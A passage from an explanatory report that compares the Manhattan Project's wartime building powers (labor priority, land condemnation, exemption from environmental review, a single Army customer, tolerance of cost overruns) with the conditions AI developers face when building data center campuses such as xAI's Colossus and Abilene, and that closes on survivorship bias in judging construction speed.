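| Priority for materials and labor | Legal priority, with competition from other war programs | Only what money can buy | Priority orders for equipment |
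| Power to take land | Condemnation | None, though utilities can often take routes for power lines | Federal sites, or condemnation for a public use |
| Little environmental law or local veto | Almost complete freedom | Partial, and varies by state | Exemptions and state control of zoning |
| Single customer | The Army | Sometimes | A long-term government contract |
| Tolerance of failure and accidents | Very high for cost; injuries reportedly low | High for cost, lower for injuries | Loans and guarantees |

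The Manhattan Project had legal priority but still could not get all the workers it wanted. It recruited nationwide during a critical labor shortage, competing with other war programs. At Hanford, turnover fell substantially only after pay and recreation improved, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An AI developer can raise pay without government help. For equipment, the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to keep renewing, lets the government move defense-related orders to the front of a supplier's queue. That could speed up one campus, but it would delay other customers and would not produce more transformers.

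**Land.** The government filed to condemn the Hanford land on February 23, 1943, and crews broke ground the next month. Some owners went to court over the price, and the Army settled to save time. At Oak Ridge, officials approved the purchase of 59,000 acres in September 1942, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*, three months before Roosevelt authorized K-25. About 3,000 residents had to sell and leave. AI developers rarely need condemnation for the campus itself, because they can pay well above the price of farmland. It would help more with power lines and pipelines that cross many owners' land.

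The wartime plants needed no zoning vote or environmental review, and because they were secret, most neighbors didn't know enough to object. The federal government has estimated that the remaining cleanup at Hanford will cost $364 billion to $589 billion. Most of that is for Cold War waste, and a data center leaves nothing comparable, but turbines without full pollution controls also expose neighbors to pollution. Congress could exempt AI campuses from federal environmental law, and states could take zoning decisions away from counties. xAI's turbines in Mississippi temporarily had similar freedom, until residents' lawyers challenged it.

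The Army was the only customer, and it chose the design, paid the bills and used the product. xAI came closest to that when it built Colossus for its own models. Abilene involves a builder, a cloud company and an AI company, and its planned expansion reportedly failed over financing and changing forecasts. A government contract could guarantee demand, but public purchasing rules would add steps.

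Oak Ridge's builders had worked 218 million hours by August 1945, with a disabling-injury rate a quarter of the US construction average, according to a plaque recorded by the Historical Marker Project. The plaque celebrates the workers, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that builders worked faster by accepting more injuries. Working conditions were harsh in other ways. At Hanford, Black laborers poured the B Reactor's foundation in segregated crews under white foremen.

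The Army accepted waste. It paid five times the estimate for the K-25 enrichment plant and built other enrichment plants at the same time in case one method failed. AI companies can afford some of this, since a few months of revenue from a campus can exceed large cost overruns, but their lenders may not agree to pay for a second power supply that might never run.

### Correcting for the projects people remember

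The Army's powers did not make every wartime project fast. In 1942 the Army began Canol, an oil pipeline and refinery in northwestern Canada, and planned to finish within a year. Oil reached the refinery in April 1944, and the Army closed it a year later, after spending about $134 million on the project. Canol had the same kind of customer and wartime urgency as Hanford, but lists of America's past construction achievements seldom include it.

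Chance alone can also make the fastest project look exceptional. Suppose 20 equally well-run projects typically take 30 months, but luck varies enough that only about two-thirds take between 21 and 43 months. We would expect the fastest to finish in about 16 months without any special method. Colossus 2 took about that long to reach a gigawatt, although xAI's warehouse and rented turbines clearly helped. A developer who copies the fastest project's methods will therefore probably take longer than that project did.
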